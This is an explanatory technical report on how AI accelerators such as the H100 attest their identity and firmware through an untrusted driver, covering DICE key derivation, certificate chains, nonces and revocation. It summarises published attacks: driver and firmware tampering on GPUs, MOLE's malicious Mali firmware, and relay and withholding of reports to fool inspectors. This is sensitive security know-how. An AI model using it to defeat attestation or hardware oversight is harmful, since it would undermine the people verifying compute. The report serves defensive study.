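# Hardware-rooted attestation of AI accelerators when the driver cannot be trusted

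## What an accelerator driver does and why its word is not enough

In hardware-rooted attestation, an AI accelerator signs a statement about its own identity, firmware and settings with a secret key that no software on the surrounding computer can read. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a tensor processing unit (TPU), that does the bulk arithmetic of AI models. Its firmware is the software that runs on its small control processors. The accelerator sits in a host, an ordinary computer with its own processor, operating system and administrators. The host operates it through a driver, which is software that configures the accelerator, sends it work and returns its results. Part of the driver, called the kernel driver, runs inside the operating system with the operating system's privileges.

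In ordinary use, almost everything a person can learn about an accelerator comes through its driver, which is a file on a disk. The host's owner can change that file, and so can an intruder who gains control of the host. Attestation is an attempt to get at least one statement from the machine that neither of them could have forged.

### One job, from the application to the chip and back

When a program written with the PyTorch library uses an NVIDIA GPU to multiply two matrices, the most common operation in a language model, PyTorch passes the request to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. CUDA runs as an unprivileged library, so it must request memory on the card, and permission to use it, from the kernel driver. On Linux it does this with ioctls, which are numbered requests sent to special device files. Quarkslab, a security company, points out that most of these files are open to unprivileged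 users.

According to *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017), the driver then copies the compiled GPU program from the host's memory to the card's memory, flushes the card's instruction cache and starts the program. The driver also decides which parts of the host's memory the card may reach, and it checks the right of access in software when it maps them. The card then reads and writes the mapped memory by itself (direct memory access, or DMA), and the host's processor does not check the individual accesses. A separate hardware unit, the IOMMU, can filter these accesses, but the operating system configures it. When the multiplication ends, the result is in memory that the driver assigned, and PyTorch reads it from there.

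On the cards that Zhu and colleagues studied, the driver loads code into the card's auxiliary microprocessors every time the card initialises, before any job runs. They exploited this by writing replacement code that kept the original functions but could also read and write any part of the host's memory. In another experiment, they patched NVIDIA's kernel driver in memory while it was in use, making it map sensitive host memory into the address space of an unprivileged GPU program. Both attacks assume an adversary who can load a kernel module, even if only briefly.

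A card's separate processors and memory do not necessarily protect its secrets from such an adversary. PixelVault, a system for encrypting data on a GPU, kept the master key in the GPU's registers. Its design relied on the assumption that nobody could replace a GPU program once it sat entirely in the instruction cache. Zhu and colleagues found unpublished control registers that empty this cache. They overwrote the additions in a running matrix program with subtractions, and the output changed only after they flushed the cache, because until then the card was still executing the cached copy. They also found that newer CUDA software let an administrator attach a debugger to any running GPU program and read its registers. The PixelVault experiments used cards from the early 2010s, so they do not settle what a current accelerator would allow, but they do show that a host can have full command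 of a card even when the card is a physically separate computer.

Readings travel the same route in reverse. When a user runs `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's standard status command, the tool queries the kernel driver through a library, the driver gets the values from the chip, and the tool prints whatever the driver returns, such as the model name, utilisation and memory in use. Firmware versions arrive the same way. The reply contains nothing that only the chip could have produced. A modified driver can therefore return the name of a more expensive model, zero utilisation for a busy card, or the version number of a firmware update that nobody installed, and the output will look normal to the user.

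### Other people's drivers

Altering a driver takes some skill but no secret information. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules, with instructions to remove the existing driver, install the official package without its kernel modules, and then build and install the modules from source. An owner who wants the driver to answer a query differently can edit the source before building it. There are also independent drivers, such as Nova, parts of which are already in the main Linux source tree. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* describes it as the intended successor to an older community driver.

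A project named nvdriver goes further by working with NVIDIA's own software. Eric Hartford, founder of the AI company QuixiAI, used AI tools to help rewrite NVIDIA's central kernel module in Rust. Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* describes it as a clean-room implementation, meaning original work with no adapted NVIDIA code, while Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* describes AI-assisted reverse engineering. According to the project's readme, quoted in Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks*, CUDA, PyTorch and `nvidia-smi` all run on the new module without modification. If that is right, normal `nvidia-smi` output is no evidence that NVIDIA wrote the driver underneath it.

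Hartford's aim was to remove restrictions, and nothing suggests that nvdriver falsifies readings. On the Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, the project reported about a quarter more memory bandwidth than with NVIDIA's driver. Gerke's *Mehr Leistung und weniger Einschränkungen* traces most of the gain to the memory clock, which nvdriver raised from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz. At equal clocks the two drivers perform alike, and the project has since switched the higher clock off by default because some systems became unstable. Hartford also says that NVIDIA's driver blocks direct communication between consumer GPUs and limits other functions by market segment. Limits enforced by a driver apply only to owners who keep that driver, so anyone who hopes to enforce a rule on AI hardware through driver software should expect some owners to replace it.

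The evidence is limited. Linuxiac calls the project experimental and notes that nobody has independently verified the performance figures. Most of the testing was on the V100 and related GPUs; Gerke mentions successful CUDA tests on one recent consumer card and crashes on others. nvdriver also does not replace NVIDIA's firmware, which users still have to extract from the official package, according to Tom's Hardware. The project therefore shows that an outsider can replace the kernel driver, but it gives no reason to think that an outsider can replace the firmware as easily, and attestation depends on that difference.

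### Monitoring without signatures

Large operators collect GPU readings over the network instead of running `nvidia-smi` on each machine. They often use DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes each GPU's temperature, utilisation, memory use, power draw and errors as a web page for a monitoring system to fetch. The page also gives each GPU's exact model and unique identifier.

Between March and May 2026 the security company Lava scanned the internet for this tool and found more than 2,000 servers, owned by nearly 300 organisations, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The servers reported over 12,000 GPUs, including the H100, H200 and B300 models that companies use for large AI workloads. Every server sent its readings over unencrypted HTTP, and none required a login. This is partly understandable,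 because the security guidelines of Prometheus, the monitoring system that usually collects such data, do not class metrics as secret, as Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed* notes.

Lava examined leakage and disruption and did not try to forge readings. But plain HTTP carries no signature, so anyone who controls a point on the network path can change the numbers without leaving a trace in them. Encrypting the connection would protect the readings after they left the exporter, but the larger problem would remain, because the exporter would still pass on whatever the driver supplied. The unique identifier cannot prove which chip is replying, because anyone can read it, and thousands of these identifiers were on public display. To prove its identity, the chip needs something that it can use and nobody else can copy.

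The scan also found that about a quarter of the exposed servers offered debugging pages, and enough simultaneous requests to those pages could exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. A blank monitoring page may therefore mean an attack, a software fault or an owner who unplugged the machine. NVIDIA has fixed the crash flaw, which it rated 8.2 out of 10 for severity. AMD, the other large maker of data-centre GPUs, had a worse flaw in its equivalent tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns that a remote attacker could use that flaw to change the GPU's configuration.

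Some servers offer an out-of-band path, a management connection to the accelerator that bypasses the host's operating system and driver. It usually runs through a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor for power control, firmware updates and recovery. This path replaces the driver with another computer, which is not always well guarded. Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*, reports that nearly 25,000 of the controllers Lava found on the internet gave out password-derived material without a login.

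### What a signature adds

In attestation, the device itself, rather than the driver, produces a signed report about the device, but the report still passes through the driver. A verifier checks the report, and a relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing data to the machine or refusing to.

Suppose that a hospital will send patient records only to a genuine GPU with current firmware. The hospital is the relying party, and it asks a verifier to check the GPU first. The check needs a few pieces of cryptography:

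- A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, in such a way that nobody can in practice find two files with the same string. The chip computes the hash of its firmware, say 5c1e. This recorded hash is the measurement. The maker has published 5c1e as the reference value, the hash that correct firmware should have.
- A nonce is a fresh random number. The verifier picks 48213 and sends it with the request.
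- A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The chip signs the pair (5c1e, 48213) with a private key that never leaves it.
- A certificate is a statement, signed by the maker, that this public key belongs to a chip which the maker produced.

The verifier then checks that the maker's signature on the certificate is valid, that the chip's signature on the pair matches the key in the certificate, that the nonce is 48213, and that the measurement equals the reference value. If all four hold, the hospital learns that a genuine chip with the expected firmware answered this request.

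All of these messages may pass through the driver. Suppose the firmware is out of date and its hash is 88d0. An attacker in the driver can overwrite 88d0 with 5c1e, but then the signature no longer matches. He can send a good report from last month, but it contains last month's nonce. He can sign with a key of his own, but he has no certificate for it. If he drops the request, the hospital gets no report and should send no records. However, a relay attack passes all four comparisons. The attacker forwards the request to a different GPU, one that is genuine and up to date, and returns its report, which is authentic but describes the wrong chip.

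NVIDIA's supporting services for its own chips include a Remote Attestation Service, which can act as the verifier; a Reference Integrity Manifest service, which provides the reference values; and a service that uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol, a standard way to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. The company describes attestation as confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended". The hospital's example supports the first two claims for the chip and the firmware it measured. The claim that a system is operating as intended is much broader, because how a system operates also depends on software that the chip never measured.

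The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a given security claim to hold. For the claim "a genuine chip with this firmware signed this report", it contains the chip's key storage, the code that computes the measurement, the maker's handling of its own keys, and the verifier, but not the driver. The claim "the patient records stay confidential" depends on more components, including, on an ordinary host, the driver.

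### Three adversaries

How much a report can be trusted also depends on who has reason to cheat. The table lists three cases, distinguished by what the adversary can replace.

| Component | Intruder in the driver | Administrator against tenant | Owner against inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application | Yes | Yes, unless it runs in a confidential virtual machine | Yes |
| Kernel driver | Yes | Yes, unless it runs in a confidential virtual machine | Yes |
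| Host operating system | Yes, while access lasts | Yes | Yes |
| The card in the slot | No | Yes, with physical access | Yes |
| Accelerator firmware | Only with code that the chip accepts | Only with code that the chip accepts | Only with code that the chip accepts, or by physical attack |
| Maker's signing key | No | No | No |

The intruder is the mildest case, because the machine's owner is honest. An intruder does not always need an administrator's password. Quarkslab found two bugs in NVIDIA's open kernel modules that let an ordinary local program read and write kernel memory. But the intruder usually works remotely and cannot swap the card, and the owner can reinstall the software or inspect the hardware.

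In the second case a tenant, such as the hospital, rents a machine and distrusts the people who run it. The usual remedy is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host's administrators. The tenant installs its own driver inside, so the administrators no longer control the driver. But the driver may still have bugs, and it still has to reach the card over connections that the administrators control.

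In the third case, an inspector, perhaps acting for a regulator or under an international agreement, wants to know what chips a company has and what they have been doing, and the company doesn't want to disclose this. A confidential virtual machine doesn't help by itself, because the company chooses the software inside it and the encryption keeps out the inspector as well as an administrator. The company also has physical possession of the machines, plenty of time, and control over which ones the inspector sees. Almost the only things it lacks are the maker's signing key and, if the hardware is sound, the private keys inside the chips.

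### Two claims

Evidence that a person who controls the driver cannot forge the chip's report does not show that the system is safe to use with a bad driver. The hospital could receive an authentic, accurate report from the right GPU with the right firmware, send its records, and still lose them to a driver that copies them out of the host's memory before they reach the card.

A tenant needs both claims to be true because its data passes through the machine. An inspector has no data there to protect and could tolerate a hostile driver, as long as the report is authentic, comes from the chip in question and is firmly connected to the work the chip did. The signature in the hospital's example establishes only the first of these conditions.

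## How a chip proves its identity and measures its own firmware

The hospital's check relied on the GPU to hash its own firmware correctly and to sign the hash with a key that nobody else could use. Neither is easy to guarantee when the driver delivers the firmware. An attacker who got his own firmware onto the chip could make it report any hash he chose and sign that hash with the chip's real key. Chip makers usually combine two defences. They make the chip reject firmware that they have not signed, and they make the signing key depend on the firmware that is running. Both start from a root of trust, meaning the fixed hardware, code and secret key on which every later check depends.

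### Refusing firmware and recording it

In secure boot, each piece of code checks the maker's signature on the next piece before running it, and stops the start-up if the signature is wrong. In measured boot, each piece of code records a hash of the next piece, then runs it regardless of the hash. A chip can have either without the other. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) lists them as separate features of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA introduced encrypted firmware and firmware revocation in earlier generations, and added measured boot and a root of trust on the GPU die with Hopper.

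Secure boot can protect the firmware on a chip, but it gives a remote verifier such as the hospital no evidence to inspect. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) claims that secure boot guarantees authentic firmware at all times, because the hardware also blocks changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset. Even if this is true, the hospital cannot tell whether a card has secure boot, because a counterfeit without it would also start normally.

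A valid signature also shows who released the firmware, but not whether it is the release the hospital wants. Suppose version 7 has a security hole that version 8 repairs. The maker signed both, so an attacker who controls the driver can give the chip version 7, and secure boot will accept it unless the maker has revoked it. Measured boot records the hash of version 7, so the hospital can see from the report that the firmware is old. This is why Nertney and Mandakolathur treat attestation as an extra step after secure boot, in which the hardware provides evidence of its firmware level and configuration.

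A hash recorded during measured boot is only as reliable as the code that recorded it. Secure boot helps by keeping unknown code off the chip. The DICE standard adds a protection that still works if secure boot fails.

### A signing key that depends on the firmware

DICE stands for Device Identifier Composition Engine, a small mechanism that runs before any firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), published by the industry body that maintains the standard, sets out its work after every reset:

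1. The engine hashes the first piece of firmware.
2. It combines this hash with the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random value specific to the chip, which makers typically burn into fuses. The result is called the Compound Device Identifier (CDI). Despite the name, the CDI is a secret.
3. It blocks access to the UDS and erases any copies from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and hands it the CDI.

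The standard offers two formulas for the second step and considers this one the stronger:

CDI(1) = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware(1)))

Here H is a hash function and HMAC is a keyed hash, whose output nobody can compute without the key, in this case the UDS. Each piece of firmware then does the same for its successor:

CDI(n+1) = KDF(CDI(n), H(firmware(n+1)))

KDF stands for key derivation function, a one-way function that makes a new secret from an old one and some additional data. Smith and Middleton (2022) give the same rule in words in an Intel patent application, *Attestation With A Quantified Trusted Computing Base*. The chip generates its signing key from the last secret in the series. Each piece of firmware must erase its own CDI before it hands over control, or the next piece could use that CDI to calculate the secret that belongs to some other firmware.

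A toy version shows the effect of changing one byte. Each firmware image has three bytes. The toy hash is the first byte plus twice the second plus three times the third. The toy KDF computes 5 × (old secret) + 7 × (hash) and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The final secret s is the private signing key, and the public key is the remainder of 2^s after division by 101.

| Step | Original | One byte changed |
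|---|---|---|
| Fused secret (UDS) | 17 | 17 |
| First firmware | 4, 9, 2 | 4, **8**, 2 |
| Its hash | 28 | 26 |
| CDI(1) | 87 | 73 |
| Second firmware | 6, 1, 8 | 6, 1, 8 |
| Its hash | 32 | 32 |
| CDI(2), the private key | 77 | 7 |
| Public key | 61 | 27 |

The second firmware is identical in both columns but gets a different key because the code before it changed. The altered firmware can still report a hash of 28, but it has to sign that report with private key 7, and the signature will not match public key 61. To calculate 77, it would need either 87, which the chip never produced during this start, or 17, which the engine has already locked. The toy functions are too weak for real use, because anyone who knows 7 and 32 can recover 73 with school algebra. With a real hash function such as SHA-384, this is infeasible.

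DICE still requires trust. The engine does not measure itself, and the standard lets the manufacturer update it, normally without changing the CDI, so a verifier cannot tell from the keys that the engine has changed. If a bug in genuine firmware leaks its CDI, whoever obtains the value can impersonate the device. According to the standard, the manufacturer or even the owner may also know the UDS, depending on how it got into the chip. A tenant might accept that, but an inspector should not accept a UDS that the owner knows, because the owner could then calculate all the later keys on an ordinary computer and sign anything with them.

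### A chain of certificates

A legitimate security patch changes the key just as malware does, so a verifier cannot identify a good chip by checking only for public key 61. Instead, an earlier key signs a certificate for each new key, and the certificate includes the hash of the firmware that the new key belongs to. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2024) defines extra fields for these hashes in X.509 certificates, the format that secure websites use. The standard is still changing, and a release candidate for version 1.3, *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), went out for public comment in July.

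NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* documents a complete chain of this kind. BlueField-3 is a network processor rather than an AI accelerator, but the document shows what a full public description looks like.

| Certificate | Where it comes from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | The BlueField-3 software image | The upper part of the chain |
| L4 | Production, in write-protected memory | The link to this particular device |
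| L5 | Generated at each start | SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware |
| L6 | Generated at each start | SHA-384 hash of the runtime firmware, and the key that signs the measurements |

If an attacker gets altered runtime firmware past secure boot, L1 to L5 stay the same, but L6 contains a different key and an unfamiliar hash. The verifier can then tell that the chip is a genuine BlueField-3 with the wrong firmware. If the attacker alters the first firmware instead, that firmware might put a false hash into L6, but the hash in L5 would reveal the change. The attacker cannot reuse an old L6 certificate either, because the altered firmware cannot calculate the matching private key.

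The device sends this chain over SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard for proving a device's identity, reporting its measurements and opening an encrypted session. BlueField-3 follows an early draft of the DICE certificate rules and stores its firmware hashes under an identifier that the official registry reserves for a different data structure. A verifier that follows the registry strictly could therefore misread the hashes.

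### How an H100 starts

NVIDIA has published less about the inside of its GPUs. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They could not observe the GPU's closed firmware directly, so they added logging to NVIDIA's open kernel driver, intercepted calls made by NVIDIA's closed libraries, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested on an AMD server with H100s, one of which they assigned to a confidential virtual machine. They observed what they report about the driver's side, but inferred much of what they report about the chip's interior.

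Three small processors on the chip matter here. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and is the chip's internal root of trust. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. The Secure Processor, known as SEC2, decrypts and checks data for confidential computing. Gu and colleagues' account, together with the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, gives this sequence:

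1. The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host. It begins with code in read-only memory, which authenticates the rest of the FSP's firmware.
2. The driver loads later and waits until the FSP has finished. It unpacks two firmware images, which normally come with the driver package, and puts them in unprotected host memory. One is GSP-FMC, a small loader. The other is GSP-RM, the resource manager that will run the GPU.
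3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of GSP-FMC, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies GSP-FMC into the chip, checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the loader.
5. GSP-FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, checks it in turn and starts it.

The driver delivers the firmware to the chip and chooses when to send it, much like the driver on the older cards that Zhu and colleagues attacked. Unlike those cards, the H100 checks the firmware it receives. It copies each image before checking it, which prevents an attacker from passing the check with a good image and then changing the file in host memory.

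In the step 3 message, the driver supplies both the signature and the public key for checking it, so an attacker could sign his own firmware and send his own public key. The check works only if the FSP can recognise NVIDIA's key, for example by comparing it with a hash stored in the chip. The kernel documentation doesn't explain how the FSP recognises the key, although Gu and colleagues state that the images must carry NVIDIA's signature.

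The kernel documentation describes this exchange for Nova, the newer driver in the Linux source tree. No step in the sequence checks the driver itself, so an altered driver can still start the GPU if it delivers firmware signed by NVIDIA. A successful secure boot is therefore not evidence that the driver is unaltered.

Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's own read-only code does. In a forum thread titled *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an NVIDIA engineer explains that this external root of trust controls the board's flash memory, including updates. It can also attest to itself and to the contents of the flash over an out-of-band path, so a verifier can get some evidence about the board without involving the driver.

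### The H100's keys and measurements

NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a separate Attestation Key, which it derives by mixing its fused secret with firmware measurements, as in DICE. It uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the Attestation Key. A firmware update can therefore change the key that signs the reports without changing the GPU's permanent identity. Gu and colleagues describe the inputs only as the fused secret and "specific firmware measurements", so it is unclear how much of the firmware could change without affecting the key.

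The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate. The kernel driver supplies the other three, for the provisioner, the model and NVIDIA's root authority. A driver that altered one of the middle certificates would break the signature on it. But the root certificate is self-signed, so a malicious driver could create its own root and build a false chain under it in which every signature would be valid. NVIDIA's verifier therefore discards the root that the driver supplies and uses its own local copy. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

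The report itself has room for 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with NVIDIA's reference values. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list what the H100 measures:

- fuse settings from the factory, such as whether debugging is possible and which firmware versions NVIDIA has revoked
- firmware from the card's own flash memory
- firmware that the driver supplied
- hardware settings made during start-up, including the firewall that separates the GPU from the host
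- settings that trusted GPU software makes later, such as whether the GPU is in production or development mode.

Most of these stay fixed for the session, but some can change after start-up. According to the forum thread, the measurements sit in dedicated hardware registers that the firmware can "extend". To extend a register, the chip replaces the old value with a hash of that value combined with the new measurement. Later firmware can therefore add to the record but cannot restore an earlier value to hide what has happened.

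### Which processor signs the report?

Public sources disagree about which of the H100's processors performs attestation. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's 2023 conference talk assigned the job to the FSP, and Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides from that talk show the FSP next to the fuses that hold the identity key. NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues follow the patents when they write that only SEC2 can read the Device Identity Key. But the NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread says that the GSP has an "Attestation partition" which signs the message. Gu and colleagues' analysis of the certificates gives this account some support, since the Device Identity Certificate corresponds to the GSP's read-only start-up code.

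Sources also disagree about the start-up sequence. The kernel documentation says that SEC2 plays no part in it on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that suggests Blackwell can start the GSP through SEC2 as well.

These accounts may describe different product generations or different parts of one procedure. NVIDIA has not clarified this. In another forum thread, *About CE and SEC2*, the company replied that SEC2 is an internal name and that it does not document such components further.

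Gu and colleagues argue that whether the FSP or SEC2 holds the identity key makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a tenant who trusts the whole chip, but less convincing for anyone who wants to know how a bug in one processor would affect the key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, while SEC2 also accepts work from NVIDIA's unprivileged CUDA software. If SEC2 holds the key, the key is probably more exposed, because more of the host's software can send input to SEC2.

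### Mali: delivery without inspection

Arm's Mali GPUs, found mainly in phones and small devices, show the risk of a chip taking firmware from the driver without checking it. Several research systems, including StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE, protect sensitive GPU work on Arm devices with a thin layer of trusted code that excludes the large driver. The reasoning is that a compromised driver can do no harm because the data is always either encrypted or in memory the driver cannot reach.

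Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MOLE*, found a gap in this reasoning. A Mali GPU contains a small microcontroller that schedules its work, and the kernel driver loads the microcontroller's firmware. They modified the firmware to write a recognisable value into ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The value appeared, so nothing had verified the firmware. The same write also worked on protected memory. They then attached their code to the interrupt that announces a new task, so that it would run whenever a task arrived.

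The compromised driver first loads the malicious firmware. The protection system then works as usual, encrypting the data, carrying it past the driver and decrypting it in protected memory. The microcontroller, which counts as part of the GPU, can then read the data there. Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that MOLE could extract data at more than 40 megabytes per second and could also alter the results of AI models without obvious signs.

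The protected memory worked as intended against the driver, but its designers had overlooked a microcontroller inside the protected area that took commands from the driver. A signed report that memory protection was on would have been true but misleading unless it also covered the microcontroller's firmware.

Lu and colleagues point out that a repair would enlarge the trusted layer, which has about 5,000 lines of code in systems of this kind. The code that deals with the firmware has about 60,000 lines, and moving all of it into the trusted layer would make that layer roughly thirteen times as large. This would undermine the main attraction of these designs, which was a small trusted layer. Mali firmware is also closed, and some device vendors put their copies on GitHub, so users can hardly audit it or tell a genuine copy from a fake.

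### FAARM's proposed repair

FAARM, Hasan's proposal, adds the missing check without new hardware. The check runs in the secure monitor, a small program on the host's Arm processor with more privilege than the operating system. The driver still fetches the firmware, but it must pass it to the monitor with a version number and the vendor's signature. The monitor hashes the firmware, checks the signature against a public key stored in the device, and compares the version number with a stored counter to block older, vulnerable firmware. If both checks pass, the monitor writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory.

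Over 100 runs, hashing and signature checking took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking took 0.22, for a total of 1.56. Hasan compares this with typical GPU start-up times of more than 100 milliseconds. FAARM also blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 to load an older version.

Hasan emulated the system in Google Colab, a cloud service for running Python code, rather than running it on a Mali GPU. The emulation used synthetic firmware and an ordinary file in place of the protected version counter. The timings support the modest claim that checking a signature takes little time. The blocked attacks show that the program rejects bad input, but not that a real Mali chip can lock its firmware memory, which the whole defence depends on. The emulation also leaves much of Lu and colleagues' objection about code size unanswered, because Hasan did not have to build a trusted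 loader for real hardware.

The published procedure also appears to contain a mistake. It accepts firmware only if the version number is higher than the stored counter, and then sets the counter to that number. At the next start, the driver would offer the same firmware again, and the monitor would reject it because its version number would now equal the counter. To work, the procedure would have to accept an equal number as well.

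FAARM removes the driver from the trusted computing base for firmware loading and replaces it with the secure monitor and its storage, the vendor's signing key, and the hardware lock. For devices without this lock, Hasan proposes a software substitute but concedes that it cannot fully prevent tampering while the device is switched off and on. An H100 checks its own firmware, whereas FAARM relies on privileged software on the host to do this, so a flaw in that software would make MOLE possible again.

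FAARM is currently a kind of secure boot, although the first A in its name stands for attestation. Hasan leaves remote attestation to future work, so a device with FAARM could refuse MOLE's firmware but could not yet give a remote verifier signed evidence of the refusal.

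## How a signed report passes safely through an untrusted driver

An H100 normally exchanges messages with a verifier through its driver, which can read, change, delay or drop any of them. The report's signature lets the verifier detect most kinds of interference, but only if the verifier makes every necessary check and does not rely on the driver for the information it checks against.

### One exchange with an H100

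Intel (2026) documents a service called Trust Authority, which checks confidential virtual machines and forwards GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Together with Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100, the documentation gives the steps of a typical exchange:

1. The verifier requests the GPU's certificates and checks them.
2. It generates a nonce of 32 random bytes and sends it to client software on the host.
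3. The client software gives the nonce to the NVIDIA Management Library, which also supplies `nvidia-smi` with its readings. The library passes the nonce to the kernel driver, which forwards it to the GPU.
4. The chip collects its 64 measurement records, adds a block of data that identifies its firmware versions, and signs all of this together with the nonce. The signing key depends on the chip's fused secret and its firmware.
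5. The driver returns the signed report, and the client software sends it to the verifier.
6. The verifier checks the report and issues a signed result.

A 32-byte nonce has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. An attacker who recorded a billion reports every second for a year would have about 3 × 10^16 reports. The chance that any of them contained the verifier's next nonce would be less than one in 10^60.

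This protection fails if the attacker can choose the nonce. Intel describes a GPU-only mode in which the client software generates the nonce. An attacker who controls the client's machine can submit an old report with its original nonce, and the two will match. A remote relying party should therefore supply its own nonce and check that the final result contains it.

### Certificates and revocation

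The driver supplies some of the certificates in step 1, including the root, but the verifier replaces that root with its own copy. If the driver invents a root and builds a false chain under it, the chain fails verification because NVIDIA's real root key never signed any part of it.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in the verifier's result, also includes a check at this stage that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. A driver therefore cannot combine a report with a certificate for different firmware.

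A genuine certificate may belong to a chip whose key has leaked, so the verifier checks each certificate with NVIDIA's revocation service. If the verifier runs on the host, the responses travel over the host's network connection, so an attacker could record a "good" response and replay it after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. To prevent this, the verifier puts a new nonce in each request and checks both the nonce and the signature in the response.

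Revocation is especially important because the GPU's certificates may never expire. In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result. The relying party should decide in advance whether to use a GPU whose certificate is on hold.

### Reference values and a misleading name

The verifier uses the version data in the report to determine which reference values to fetch. It reads two identifiers, one for the VBIOS, which is firmware in the card's own flash memory, and one for the "driver". For each, it downloads a Reference Integrity Manifest, a signed file of permitted hashes. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 as an example identifier, where GH100 is the chip in the H100 and 535.104.05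 is the driver release.

The verifier checks the format, certificates and signature of both files, again using its own copy of the root certificate. It combines the permitted hashes into one list and compares the report with that list record by record. If a record doesn't match, the GPU fails verification. NVIDIA's verifier also checks that the two files don't both cover the same record.

The values in the "driver" file cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. They do not cover the kernel driver itself, which runs on the host's processor, where the GPU does not measure it. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had compiled and loaded a modified kernel module was surprised to find that verification still passed. The driver version in a successful result therefore identifies a firmware release and does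 not show whether somebody has changed the driver.

A GPU can also pass with old firmware. The report determines which reference files the verifier fetches, so an old release will pass if NVIDIA still offers a valid file for it. NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking the certificate behind that file. If the hospital wants only current firmware, it needs to set its own minimum version.

### What a hostile driver can try

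The table assumes that the chip's keys are secure and that the verifier chose the nonce.

| Attack | What the driver does | What exposes it | Stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge | Signs an invented report and supplies its own certificates | The verifier's own copy of the root certificate | Yes |
| Alter | Changes a hash or version number in a genuine report | The signature on the report | Yes |
| Replay | Returns an old genuine report | The nonce | Yes |
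| Load old firmware | Gives the chip an outdated release that NVIDIA signed | The version in the report | Only if the relying party or NVIDIA has ruled out that version |
| Hide a revocation | Blocks the revocation service's answer or replays an old one | The nonce and signature in the answer | Yes, if a missing answer counts as failure |
| Withhold | Drops the request or the report | Nothing in the exchange | No |
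| Relay | Sends the nonce to a different, genuine GPU and returns its report | Nothing in the exchange | No |

The attacker cannot make an old report pass as new by inserting the new nonce, because the signature would no longer match. Relaying succeeds because he does not have to change anything. The attestation result contains a unique identifier for the GPU, but the hospital cannot tell from it which machine the GPU is in. To stop relaying, the hospital would need a link between the report and the machine that will receive its records.

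### Why silence must count as failure

Cryptography cannot force a driver to deliver a message. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing is not meant to guarantee availability, and that anyone who controls the host can deny service. The verifier therefore needs a rule for handling missing reports.

Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs and has disabled a required security setting on 20 of them. Signing a report does not hide its contents, so the company's driver can see which reports will fail and drop only those. An inspector will then receive 980 passing reports and no failing ones. If the inspector counts every missing report as a failure, he will find the 20 GPUs, although he will not yet know what is wrong with them.

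The same problem can arise within a single machine. Intel's service accepts reports from up to eight GPUs in one request and returns one overall result for them. If a hostile driver concealed one of eight GPUs, the overall result for the other seven could still be "true". The relying party therefore has to know how many GPUs to expect. An inspector also needs an independent inventory, because a GPU the company never declared will not appear as missing.

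Uncompromised machines also sometimes fail to respond, for instance when software crashes or the network is down. A verifier can allow for this by setting a deadline and retrying a few times, each with a new nonce, before it records a failure. A false alarm usually does the hospital little harm, because it can send its records to another machine. But an inspector may have to investigate on site, so many false alarms could make the rule hard to maintain.

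### A route around the driver

The verifier can also reach some hardware through the out-of-band path. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues at NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, sets out a common design for this path. They wrote it for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared data-centre designs.

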